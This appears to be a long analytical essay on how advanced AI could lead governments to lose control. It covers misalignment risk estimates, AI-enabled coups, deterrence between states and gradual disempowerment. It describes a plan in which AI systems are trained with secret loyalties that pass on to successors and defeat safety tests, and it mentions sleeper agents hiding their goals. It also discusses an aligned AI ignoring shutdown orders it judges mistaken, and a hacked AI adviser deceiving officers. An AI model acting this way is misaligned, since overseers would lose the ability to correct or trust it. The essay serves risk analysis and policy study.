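The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so changing one while holding the others fixed changes the total in proportion. A reader who thinks alignment is harder than Carlsmith does might raise the third premise from 40% to 80%, which would double the total to 10.3%. A reader who trusts governments to contain early failures might cut the fifth premise to 10%, which would lower the total to 1.3%. Someone who is certain that APS systems will exist by 2070 would set the first premise at 100%, for a total of 7.9%. Raising the last premise to 100% would make little difference, bringing the total to 5.4%.

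In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't include a new figure for each premise, but modest changes would be enough to produce that total. For example, raising the first premise to 85% and the third to 60% gives 10.1%. His low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. The numbers are useful for identifying where people disagree, but they are not measurements.

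One complaint is that the method makes the estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so each extra premise lowers the result. Six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%. People may also fail to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating the later ones. Carlsmith repeated the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

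### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the danger is far greater. They and their colleagues there set out the case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025, a month before the pair's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. If researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, they write, "the expected outcome is human extinction", which would also end governments. They think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

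Part of the gap with Carlsmith arises because Bensinger and colleagues ask what happens if someone builds superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that nobody builds APS systems or has much reason to. Without his first two premises, his figure is 9.9%. If he gave each of the remaining four a probability of 95%, it would be 81%. So most of the disagreement is about how hard it is to give AI the right goals and whether people could contain a partial failure.

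Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go to show how quickly AI can progress. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI, but weaker evidence that AI could overpower a state. Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily play itself millions of times, but no system can practice taking over a real state millions of times to learn which attempts work. Simulations and written accounts of past coups might make up for some of this missing practice, but how much is very uncertain.

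Amodei also disputes the claim that the goals would very likely be wrong, arguing that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a humanlike motive need not be a safe one, and that training still selects for behaviour that looks good to people. That answer makes misalignment a serious possibility, but showing that it is nearly certain would require knowing how training shapes the goals of systems much more capable than any researchers have studied.

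Estimates from other people who work on AI vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. He may be right that this is the greater danger, but that would not make the risk of AI causing extinction small.

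### Could an aligned system still be beyond control?

All of this assumes that something goes wrong with a system's goals. But OpenAI argued in a statement of 30 November 2026 that even if people built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, takes this to mean that a system far smarter than its makers could become impossible to monitor or steer, however good its design.

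This looks like a contradiction at first. If the system's goals match what people intend, and people intend to be able to switch it off, it will let them. People also control many things they don't understand. A passenger can direct a taxi driver without knowing how an engine works, and presidents have commanded nuclear arsenals without being physicists.

But the passenger knows where the taxi is supposed to go and will notice if it arrives somewhere else. Suppose a finance minister asks a perfectly aligned superintelligence for a budget. The system offers three, each based on a model of the economy that no human economist can follow, and recommends one. It answers every question honestly, but the minister cannot tell a good answer from a bad one and has no basis for choosing except the recommendation. The minister could still reject all three or switch the system off, but could no longer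 direct it towards one policy rather than another for the minister's own reasons.

A system aligned with what people value, rather than what they literally say, might also ignore a shutdown order if it decided that the order was a mistake and that ignoring it was best for everyone. Developers can try to prevent this by defining alignment to include obeying shutdown orders, but the system would then also obey a foolish order or one from a tyrant.

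OpenAI's argument is therefore strong when applied to directing AI but much weaker when applied to shutting it down. It is more persuasive in practice, because nobody would know that a system was perfectly aligned. People would have to infer its goals from what they could observe, and a poorer understanding would leave more possibilities open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, already called it alarming that OpenAI's Astra model was so hard to monitor. Constantin reports that, under OpenAI's proposal, limits on AI could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Adjustable limits fit an argument about the gap between people and machines better than a fixed ceiling would.

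Parliaments control armies that could easily defeat them, because soldiers accept their authority and because members of parliament can find out roughly what the army is doing. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, therefore goes too far in rejecting as incoherent the idea of building superintelligence and keeping control of it. Alignment might lead a superintelligence to accept a parliament's authority in something like the way soldiers do, but it would not by itself let the parliament find out what the superintelligence was doing.

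## How could people who command superintelligence overpower governments?

Anyone who wants to seize or keep power depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. AI that could do their work might end that dependence.

### Why a coup takes so many people

Soldiers or other members of an elite seized power in more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the report for Forethought, a research group that studies the large-scale effects of advanced AI. Plotters have rarely needed the whole army. A few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, often by making the coup look certain to succeed, so that nobody wanted to oppose it.

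But even a few battalions contain hundreds or thousands of people who would have to go along with the plan. In mature democracies, soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same, so a plotter can't count on any of them to take part.

Large numbers also make a plot hard to hide. Suppose, as an illustration, that each person who hears of it has a 1% chance of informing the authorities, whatever the others do. With 5 people in the plot, the chance that nobody informs is 95%. With 100 people it is 37%, and with 500 it is below 1%. Real plotters choose accomplices more carefully than this, but they still have good reason to keep the group small, which until now meant doing without an army.

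Forethought's April 2025 report considers AI that could change this by surpassing top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and persuasion, and by controlling robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when the report came out. Forethought calculates that if these systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does, one AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

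This estimate depends heavily on how much computing power the systems need. If they needed a thousand times as much as a brain, they would do the work of only 5 to 50 million people. Even that is more people than any army in the world has, so the argument holds even if there is a large error in the calculation. The argument is weaker for physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and might cost less than $1 after mass production, but nobody had yet built a robot that could match a soldier at every task.

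### AI that obeys whoever is in charge

Forethought calls AI "singularly loyal" when it obeys one person or a very small group. A leader could demand such AI openly, because the demand would look ordinary. Presidents are often commanders-in-chief, and chief executives are entitled to tell their companies' software what to do.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a stand-off with a rival buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers also train them to follow the law, but the army needs the robots quickly, and nobody settles what they should do when the law and the head of state conflict, so in some situations they will carry out an illegal order. The head of state now has the means for a coup, even though nobody planned one.

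A rule that robots must refuse illegal orders would offer only limited protection, because the president, the courts and the parliament may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. Today, the human operators of military AI decide such questions. A robot without an operator would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that an order was lawful, and officers may not want a weapon that can do that. A commander could also use a very capable AI adviser to word an illegal order so that the robots accepted it.

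This is the most convincing part of Forethought's case, because it requires only vague rules and a government in a hurry. Armies think carefully about who can give orders to whom, as Forethought acknowledges, and they will be cautious about weapons that act on their own. But caution is hardest to maintain in a war or an arms race, when a government would most want those weapons.

Civil servants can also resist orders by stalling, leaking documents or resigning in protest. A president who replaced them with obedient AI would no longer face this resistance. Governments also have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could have every opponent's tax returns for the past ten years checked line by line while leaving supporters alone, and each resulting prosecution might be lawful.

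### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system would appear to work for the army or the ministry that bought it, as a spy does. Forethought thinks the likeliest culprit is the head of a leading AI company, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might try it too. The plan would go roughly like this:

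1. The chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal as well.
3. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors and works hard to pass every safety test.
4. The army buys robots, or the software that runs them, from the company or from a supplier that used the company's AI.
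5. One day the chief executive gives the order.

In April 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult for anyone to build hidden goals into a prominent AI system unnoticed. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but the deception was basic and easy to detect, and the training took a lot of technical work. The plan therefore depends heavily on AI first taking over all the research, after which there may be nobody left to notice. While dozens of people still work on a model, the chief executive has to deceive or recruit them, and so still faces the problem of organizing a large conspiracy.

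Detection could improve too, but Forethought worries that auditors will be at a disadvantage because they may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or because the company may not let them see the training data and the inside of the model. It does not assume that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one. The army's own inspectors would be testing a robot whose disloyalty came from a model several generations earlier, which they had never seen.

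The chief executive would also have trouble knowing whether the plan had worked. Retraining might have weakened the loyalty at any point in the chain, and an army of robots cannot rehearse a coup without someone noticing. This uncertainty might stop a cautious plotter from ever giving the order. If a reckless one gave it and only some of the robots obeyed, a civil war could follow.

### The best AI in very few hands

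A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the most capable AI to itself, even if the army had no robots. If everyone had equally good AI, people could use it to keep one another in check. But Forethought expects access to narrow, because fewer companies will be able to compete and fewer people inside each company will be able to use its best models.

Access to the most advanced AI could narrow to a few people, partly because training it is expensive. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the leading companies into one national project for security. Inside a company, staff already use new models months before the public does, and the company might restrict the most dangerous abilities even among staff. The chief executive could still demand a version without safeguards, and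 a head of state could demand the same on national security grounds. Many researchers now need access to do their jobs, but they would lose that reason for access if AI took over those jobs.

A board of directors is supposed to keep a chief executive in check, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. A chief executive with the best AI in the world might outwit the board, or the board might help the chief executive take power.

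A few companies also control most of the hardware. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at 83% in early 2026, and reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This concentration is a danger if one of those companies tries to overpower a government. It is more of an obstacle for a developer that rents its computers from one of them, since the owner could notice what the computers were doing or cut off access.

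A company would also start with far less income than a large state. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter. To overpower a large state, a company would have to make up most of that difference with AI before the state decided to stop it.

### From an advantage to a seizure of power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three of them depend on weapons the state has already deployed.

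| Route | Who might try it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | A head of state or a general | Autonomous weapons that put one person's orders above the law |
| Secret loyalty | The head of an AI company | Autonomous weapons that compromised AI helped to design |
| Hacking | A few people with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else | Autonomous weapons that share the same flaws |
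| Secret build-up | A company or senior official with automated factories | Enough time to make weapons before anyone intervenes |

Attackers who hacked an army would not have to control all of its machines. They could disable some and use the rest. If one company's AI had designed most of the army's weapons in a hurry, it might have reused the same software in all of them, and a handful of flaws could then let attackers hack most of the army's weapons.

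The secret build-up is the only one of the four in which a private company could defeat a state without turning the state's own weapons against it. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its research, invents years' worth of technology within months and raises trillions of dollars to build factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones that neutralise key military and government officials.

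Nobody can hide trillions of dollars' worth of factories, and the government in the story has noticed them, since it is trying to break up the company. But the company might hide its plan to switch the factories to weapons. The coup therefore depends on making that switch faster than the government can react. A government that understood the danger could act while the factories were still making harmless products.

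Some coups would not need robots. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This kind of deception is an old method, and it would require a much less capable AI than the drone scenario. Officers could still phone friends in other regiments, so the plotters would also need to control the phones for at least a few hours.

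An elected leader might not need force. Political scientists use the word "backsliding" for what happens when a leader gradually removes the checks on his or her own power from inside the political system. Forethought imagines a head of government with sole access to AI that is superhuman at persuasion and law. The governing party wins by landslides, and the leader uses the courts selectively against opponents. The leader then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, and uses it to justify emergency powers. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone is in a position to object.

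Keeping power is a separate problem from seizing it. Drones could surround a parliament, but they could not keep hospitals open or the electricity on. If people still did that work, they could strike, and a usurper would have to bargain with them, as past usurpers have. Forethought's bleakest prediction, that a ruler could ignore strikes and even dispose of the allies who helped with the coup, applies only where AI does most of the country's work. An AI-enabled coup might therefore succeed fairly early in AI's development but collapse within weeks.

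*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a short post that accompanied the report, compares this danger with that of AI seizing power for itself. In both cases, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power. The difference is whether the AI is misaligned or a small group controls it. An argument that no AI could defeat an army therefore counts equally against both dangers. The post describes AI-enabled coups as comparable in importance to an AI takeover and much more neglected.

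A takeover by people could also lead to a takeover by AI. Forethought notes that plotters might take over a country with the help of AI that only seemed loyal, and that the AI would then take over from them.

### How a short lead in time could become a large one

Most of these routes require one group to have much better AI than everyone else, and in June 2026 no group did. Cotra wrote that month that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's AI, were fairly interchangeable.

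Cotra argues that this could change quickly even if nobody's lead in time grows. Suppose one company's models can always do what its rival's will be able to do three months later. While AI improves slowly, the gap in capability is small. If AI begins to do most AI research and progress speeds up, models will improve much more in three months, so the same lead in time will become a much larger lead in capability.

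If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of (lead ÷ doubling time). The table below is only an illustration. Its top row uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to one recent measurement for software tasks, and the other two rows use hypothetical doubling times.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in a three-month lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
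| 3.6 months | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| Month | 3 | 8 times |
| Two weeks (half a month) | 6 | 64 times |

To be 64 times as capable as its rival, a company would need a lead of almost 22 months at the slowest of these rates and three months at the fastest.

The last column does not measure power, and its meaning depends on what has doubled. If it is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, an advantage of 8 means that the leader's model can finish an eight-day job when its rival's can only finish a one-day job. The leader does not get eight times as many drones, or eight times as many police officers willing to follow its orders. Governing Transformative AI describes the advantage that people gain from AI as the result of combining access to AI with other things, such as a government's security forces. A dictator with a large secret police and the second-best AI may therefore be far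 more powerful than a company with the best AI.

Physical work also takes time. The leader in this example has only three months before its rival's models can produce the same designs, however fast its own models improve. If a weapons factory takes a year to build, the rival will have those designs long before the factory is finished. AI might speed up construction, or the company might already own suitable factories, but its advantage would then depend on those things as much as on the factor of 64.

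In other cases, a small advantage could be enough. Two teams of hackers may be almost equally good, but if only one finds a flaw in the software that runs a country's power grid, only that team can shut the grid down.

Cotra worries most about what would happen if a government had to buy its protection from the leading AI company. If no other AI could defend against that company's models, the police and the army would have to use them too, and people might depend "entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the models were loyal to the company or its chief executive, double agents would in effect run the government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

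Both outcomes depend on progress becoming very fast, as Cotra says, and on the leader staying ahead during that period. Rivals could hire away the leader's staff or steal its models, and the government could force it to share those models. But Forethought expects the leader to have ways to pull further ahead, including buying up chips, lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, and sabotage.

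A reader named Linch commented under Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. The executive branch would then control which models were released and have a large say in their goals. Linch did not find this reassuring, because power would still be concentrated, but with the head of government at the top.

### Who would end up in control?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, tried to put numbers on these possibilities. The author, who uses a pseudonym, published the piece in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026 and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

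Heads of government play a part in more than half of that risk. The two likeliest routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI and that a democratic leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%. That figure probably leaves out the partnership with a head of government, because nonplus's main explanation for it is that a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

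The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve the alignment problem, meaning that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Anyone who doubts either condition would arrive at a lower figure. For example, a reader who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that people would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, would put the chance of both at 40%. That would reduce the 23% to 9.2%, and the share for company leaders from 8% to 3.2%.

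The 23% applies only to futures in which alignment succeeds. Carlsmith's 5% is the chance of catastrophes that happen when alignment fails, and it already includes the possibility that nobody builds such systems. So comparing them doesn't show that ambitious people are more than four times as dangerous as misaligned machines.

These numbers are guesses with wide ranges, and nonplus presents them as guesses. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep an author's estimates consistent, but it doesn't add evidence, and no country has ever had an AI-enabled coup from which anyone could estimate a rate.

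The outcome in nonplus's figures, fewer than 25 people ending up with everything, is also much more extreme than the fall of a government. A general who seized one country with drones and ruled it for ten years would not count. The chance that people use AI to overthrow some government somewhere must therefore be higher, but the figures don't show how much higher.

The ranking of the culprits is more useful than the percentages because readers can check the reason for it. A head of government already has infrastructure and recognised authority, which a company lacks, as Amodei also pointed out.

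Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary, because one project would give a few officials exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought's work on world government tentatively prefers a government-led project to a private one if the first project to build AGI might grow into a world government. These positions are compatible, since someone could want several projects and still want the state to run the most important one. But they show how hard it is to protect the state from companies without making its own leaders more dangerous.

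### One state against another

If an autocracy overtook the democracies in AI, the governments at risk would be foreign ones, because its rulers would already be in charge at home and would not need a coup. Hendrycks and colleagues give the fullest account of how it might overpower those governments and what could prevent it.

They expect AI chips to become a foundation of national power. A country's influence used to depend on its wealth and population, but with enough chips it could run AI workers in place of people. Superintelligence would also speed up every kind of military research at once. If only one country had it, that country might be able to overwhelm the others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs.

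Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison, because the Aztecs had no means of retaliating against Spain itself. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" might wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon or overwhelm its army with drones, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would be safe from retaliation, perhaps because it had learned to track the submarines and mobile launchers that are supposed to survive a first strike, or had built defences that could stop the missiles. Rival governments might stay in office, but only on that country's terms.

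A rival that saw this coming would have a motive to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to base a system of deterrence on that motive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares to attack because the other side would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would not make an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil a training run, hack the datacentre or, as a last resort, bomb it.

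Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already close to this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they propose that states tell one another in advance which steps would provoke which responses, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what goes on inside them. Each measure is meant to keep a limited act of sabotage from growing into a war.

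Whether the threat would work depends on what a rival can find out and what it is prepared to risk. Suppose a government considers a war over sabotage one-fifth as bad as living under another country's strategic monopoly, and is sure that sabotage would lead to that war. If sabotage always worked, it would make sense whenever the project had more than a 20% chance of producing a monopoly. If sabotage worked only half the time, that chance would have to be above 40%.

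Nobody knows how to estimate that chance from the outside. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but the step that takes an AI project from useful to dominant could be a software improvement that doesn't change how the datacentre looks. A government could set its threshold too low and attack harmless projects, or set it too high and act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise much of this difficulty. They treat preparing cyberattacks on datacentres as a well-defined technical task, but consider surveillance of rival projects and choosing thresholds to be problems with no clean solution.

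Fast progress would leave governments less time to confirm their suspicions about a project. If capability doubled every two weeks, a government that took two months to do so would face a project 16 times as capable as the one it had first noticed. Governments in this position would be tempted to act on weaker evidence. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because the other side can repair the damage and spread its chips over more sites. It would then have a grievance and a reason to hide its work.

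Hendrycks and colleagues' historical examples are not very encouraging either. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A rival's progress can push people towards drastic ideas, but the United States did not attack either country, and both got the bomb. Soviet and Chinese leaders had correctly judged that they could finish before anyone stopped them, and the leaders of an AI project might make the same judgement.

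If MAIM did work, it would limit the authority of the states it protected. A government could no longer decide what companies built on its territory, because a foreign power would have an effective veto, backed by force. Governments have accepted a similar limit under nuclear weapons treaties, which allow foreign inspectors into power stations, but those governments agreed to the inspections, and the inspectors do not use force.

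## Could governments lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it?

Governments could also lose control gradually, without a coup, a runaway AI system or a foreign attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how. It argues that people could lose their influence for good even if AI never sought power or improved suddenly. Companies, voters and officials would only have to keep choosing AI over people whenever it did a job better or more cheaply.

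### Why governments need their citizens

People influence a government openly when they vote or protest, but they also influence it because it needs them. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that states became more responsive to their populations because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

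A government's need for its population may do more than elections to keep it serving the public. Nobody can be sure, because no government has ever been able to do without its people. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and fought the wars, elections could continue, but a government would have much less to lose by ignoring or cancelling them.

### How the economy, culture and the state would change

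For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could leave workers with few other tasks to move to. A company that required human approval for every decision would also lose business to faster rivals that didn't.

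In one simplified model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, many voters would be getting richer during the years when they could most easily protect their position.

Suppose a country collects $100 in tax, $80 from wages and $20 from companies. AI then triples its revenue to $300, but only $10 of that comes from wages. A general strike would have cost the government at least 80% of its revenue before the change, but would cost it only about 3% afterward. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the hopeful point that growth from AI could pay for better public services without higher tax rates. The government in this example could afford those services, but its citizens could no longer force it to provide them by refusing to work.

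Culture would change too. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and one odd chatbot is weak evidence that culture as a whole would change. But such a change would matter to governments, because they rely on people accepting their authority, and that acceptance depends on what people read and hear.

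Ministers might ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean. The laws could become so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them. Parliament would still vote, but its members might have no independent way to judge what they were voting for.

These parts of society may fail to correct one another, because fixing a problem in one can create a problem in another. If wages collapse, for instance, the state can pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them. A government could protect people from manipulative AI by regulating what they see, but this would give it more power over what they believe. Giving voters more power would help only if AI had not already shaped their opinions. Companies that grew rich from automation could also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco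 industry did for decades.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit describes a "shell game" in which experts assume that something outside their own field will solve the problem, as when an economist trusts the state to fix it or a political scientist trusts culture. This is a good warning against easy answers, but it doesn't prove that every answer fails. Pensioners do little paid work and often live on money from the state, yet politicians court them because they vote. They are safer than a whole population without work would be, though, because most workers expect to become pensioners and want the same treatment.

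### What oil states can tell us

Some governments get much of their income from abroad, usually by selling oil, rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that such a government can fund itself without taxing its citizens, which makes it more independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, extends the comparison to AI, which could also separate a country's wealth from its people's work.

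Research on oil supports a more limited claim. Most published studies find that oil harms democracy, according to Smith and Waldner, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no such harm. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined their data and models. They accepted that there might have been no harm before the 1970s, but found a pronounced harmful effect from about 1980. They think this is because governments in developing countries had by then captured oil profits that used to go to foreign companies.

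Smith and Waldner argue that any resource curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and so did Indonesia. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* describes the country's democratic accountability as remarkably high. A government that can manage without taxing its citizens may therefore still answer to them, especially if it did so before the money arrived.

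If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who collects the profits from AI. A government whose people buy all their AI from foreign companies might end up poor rather than independent. One that taxed AI heavily to share the gains would be more like the oil states after the 1970s. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI models process, and urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. That is a sensible reason to act early, but a government that later lost the incentive could repeal the taxes.

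The comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect. Oil money replaces only taxpayers, but AI could replace both taxpayers and soldiers. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money when a revolution overthrew him in 1979. The comparison overstates the danger in another respect, because oil states can sell to foreigners and neglect the rest of their economy, whereas many of the AI companies' customers will be at home. Those customers might eventually be other automated companies, but until then the government has a reason to keep its citizens solvent.

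### Dependence that nobody can undo

A government that no longer needed its citizens would still depend on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this dependence could grow in three stages. In "self-reinforcing dependence", AI speeds up work so much that people need more AI to keep up. In "irreversible entanglement", people have lost the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off would be too disruptive. Finally, in "cession of authority", people remain formally in charge while the systems make the important decisions.

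A careful government could go through all three in air defence, for example. At first, an officer has five minutes to decide what to do about three incoming missiles. Then a rival builds drones that can arrive 600 at a time, which leaves the officer half a second for each. The defence ministry lets an AI system choose the targets and gives the officer a veto. In exercises, the vetoes mostly make things worse, so the ministry restricts them. The rival sees the faster defence and automates its attacks further, and the ministry has to upgrade again.

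Ten years later, the same system schedules the repairs, positions the radars and orders the ammunition. The officers who knew how to do this by hand have retired, and training new ones would leave the capital undefended for two years. One night the system identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and shoots it down. This may have started a war, even though the president still has the sole legal right to take the country into one.

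Nobody disobeyed an order, and a minister approved every change. Refusing any of them might have led to deaths. But the government could have rehearsed without the system every year, or bought two systems from different suppliers so that it could replace one at a time. A government can also depend on a technology without losing control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, yet governments regulate electricity companies without much trouble. Unlike a grid, though, the system in this example decides which aircraft are hostile.

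### A state that ignores its citizens, or one that cannot direct its machines

Gradual disempowerment could leave the state very strong while the public loses its say over how the state uses its power. The state might collect more tax, prevent more crime and provide better services than any government today, but no longer need anyone's consent.

The state itself could also weaken by relying on systems and suppliers that it could not direct. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI is becoming a form of power that cannot be classed as legal or illegal, partly because the state cannot punish an AI agent as it can a person or a company. Veitch thinks dictatorships are just as exposed as democracies, since they can neither frighten an AI agent nor count on its patriotism.

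Technology suppliers can also weaken government control. Large technology companies can move between jurisdictions more easily than the agencies that police them, and many sell security and surveillance systems to the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Veitch quotes an executive of Palantir, a data analysis company, who said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". If such companies became indispensable, governments might have to rescue them at public expense, as they rescued banks in 2008.

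Veitch conflates two kinds of dependence. Palantir is an ordinary company. An American court can fine it and officials can end its contracts, though they might hesitate if a ministry could not work without it. An AI agent that controlled its own money and ran on computers that nobody could trace would be much further beyond the law's reach. Dependence on suppliers is the more immediate danger, and governments can still use the law to address it.

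Protecting citizens from an overly powerful state means limiting its powers, but the state may need more staff, money and expertise to protect itself from its suppliers. Both dangers could occur together if a government could safely ignore its voters but depended on the company that ran its army's software.

### Would people notice in time, and could they stop it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit's include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People in these accounts hardly fight back, but English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also have different institutions, so Jedlička expects them to follow different paths rather than all gradually becoming disempowered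 together.

This is a convincing case that the process would not be smooth, but it doesn't show that the people resisting would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it grows. A country that held back from using AI might also fall behind countries that used it.

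People might not notice the loss of control early enough to resist it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink in steps too subtle to detect until it was gone. Institutions may also remove it deliberately. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI makes decisions faster than people, institutions will treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck. An official who objected would have to defend a slower, more expensive procedure whose main benefit, the ability to change course later, does not appear in any budget.

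Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, thinks AI would solve much of this problem. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if alignment succeeded, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading. They would then have strong reason to agree on a way to keep their power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

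Earlier that year, Kulveit had discussed a similar hope among alignment researchers that future aligned AI would solve the problem. He argued in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that such AI would probably come from a powerful company or government that weaker AI had already changed. If so, Davidson's AI advisers might serve that institution rather than the person asking for advice. A warning is also of limited use to a finance minister whose ministry can no longer collect taxes without AI.

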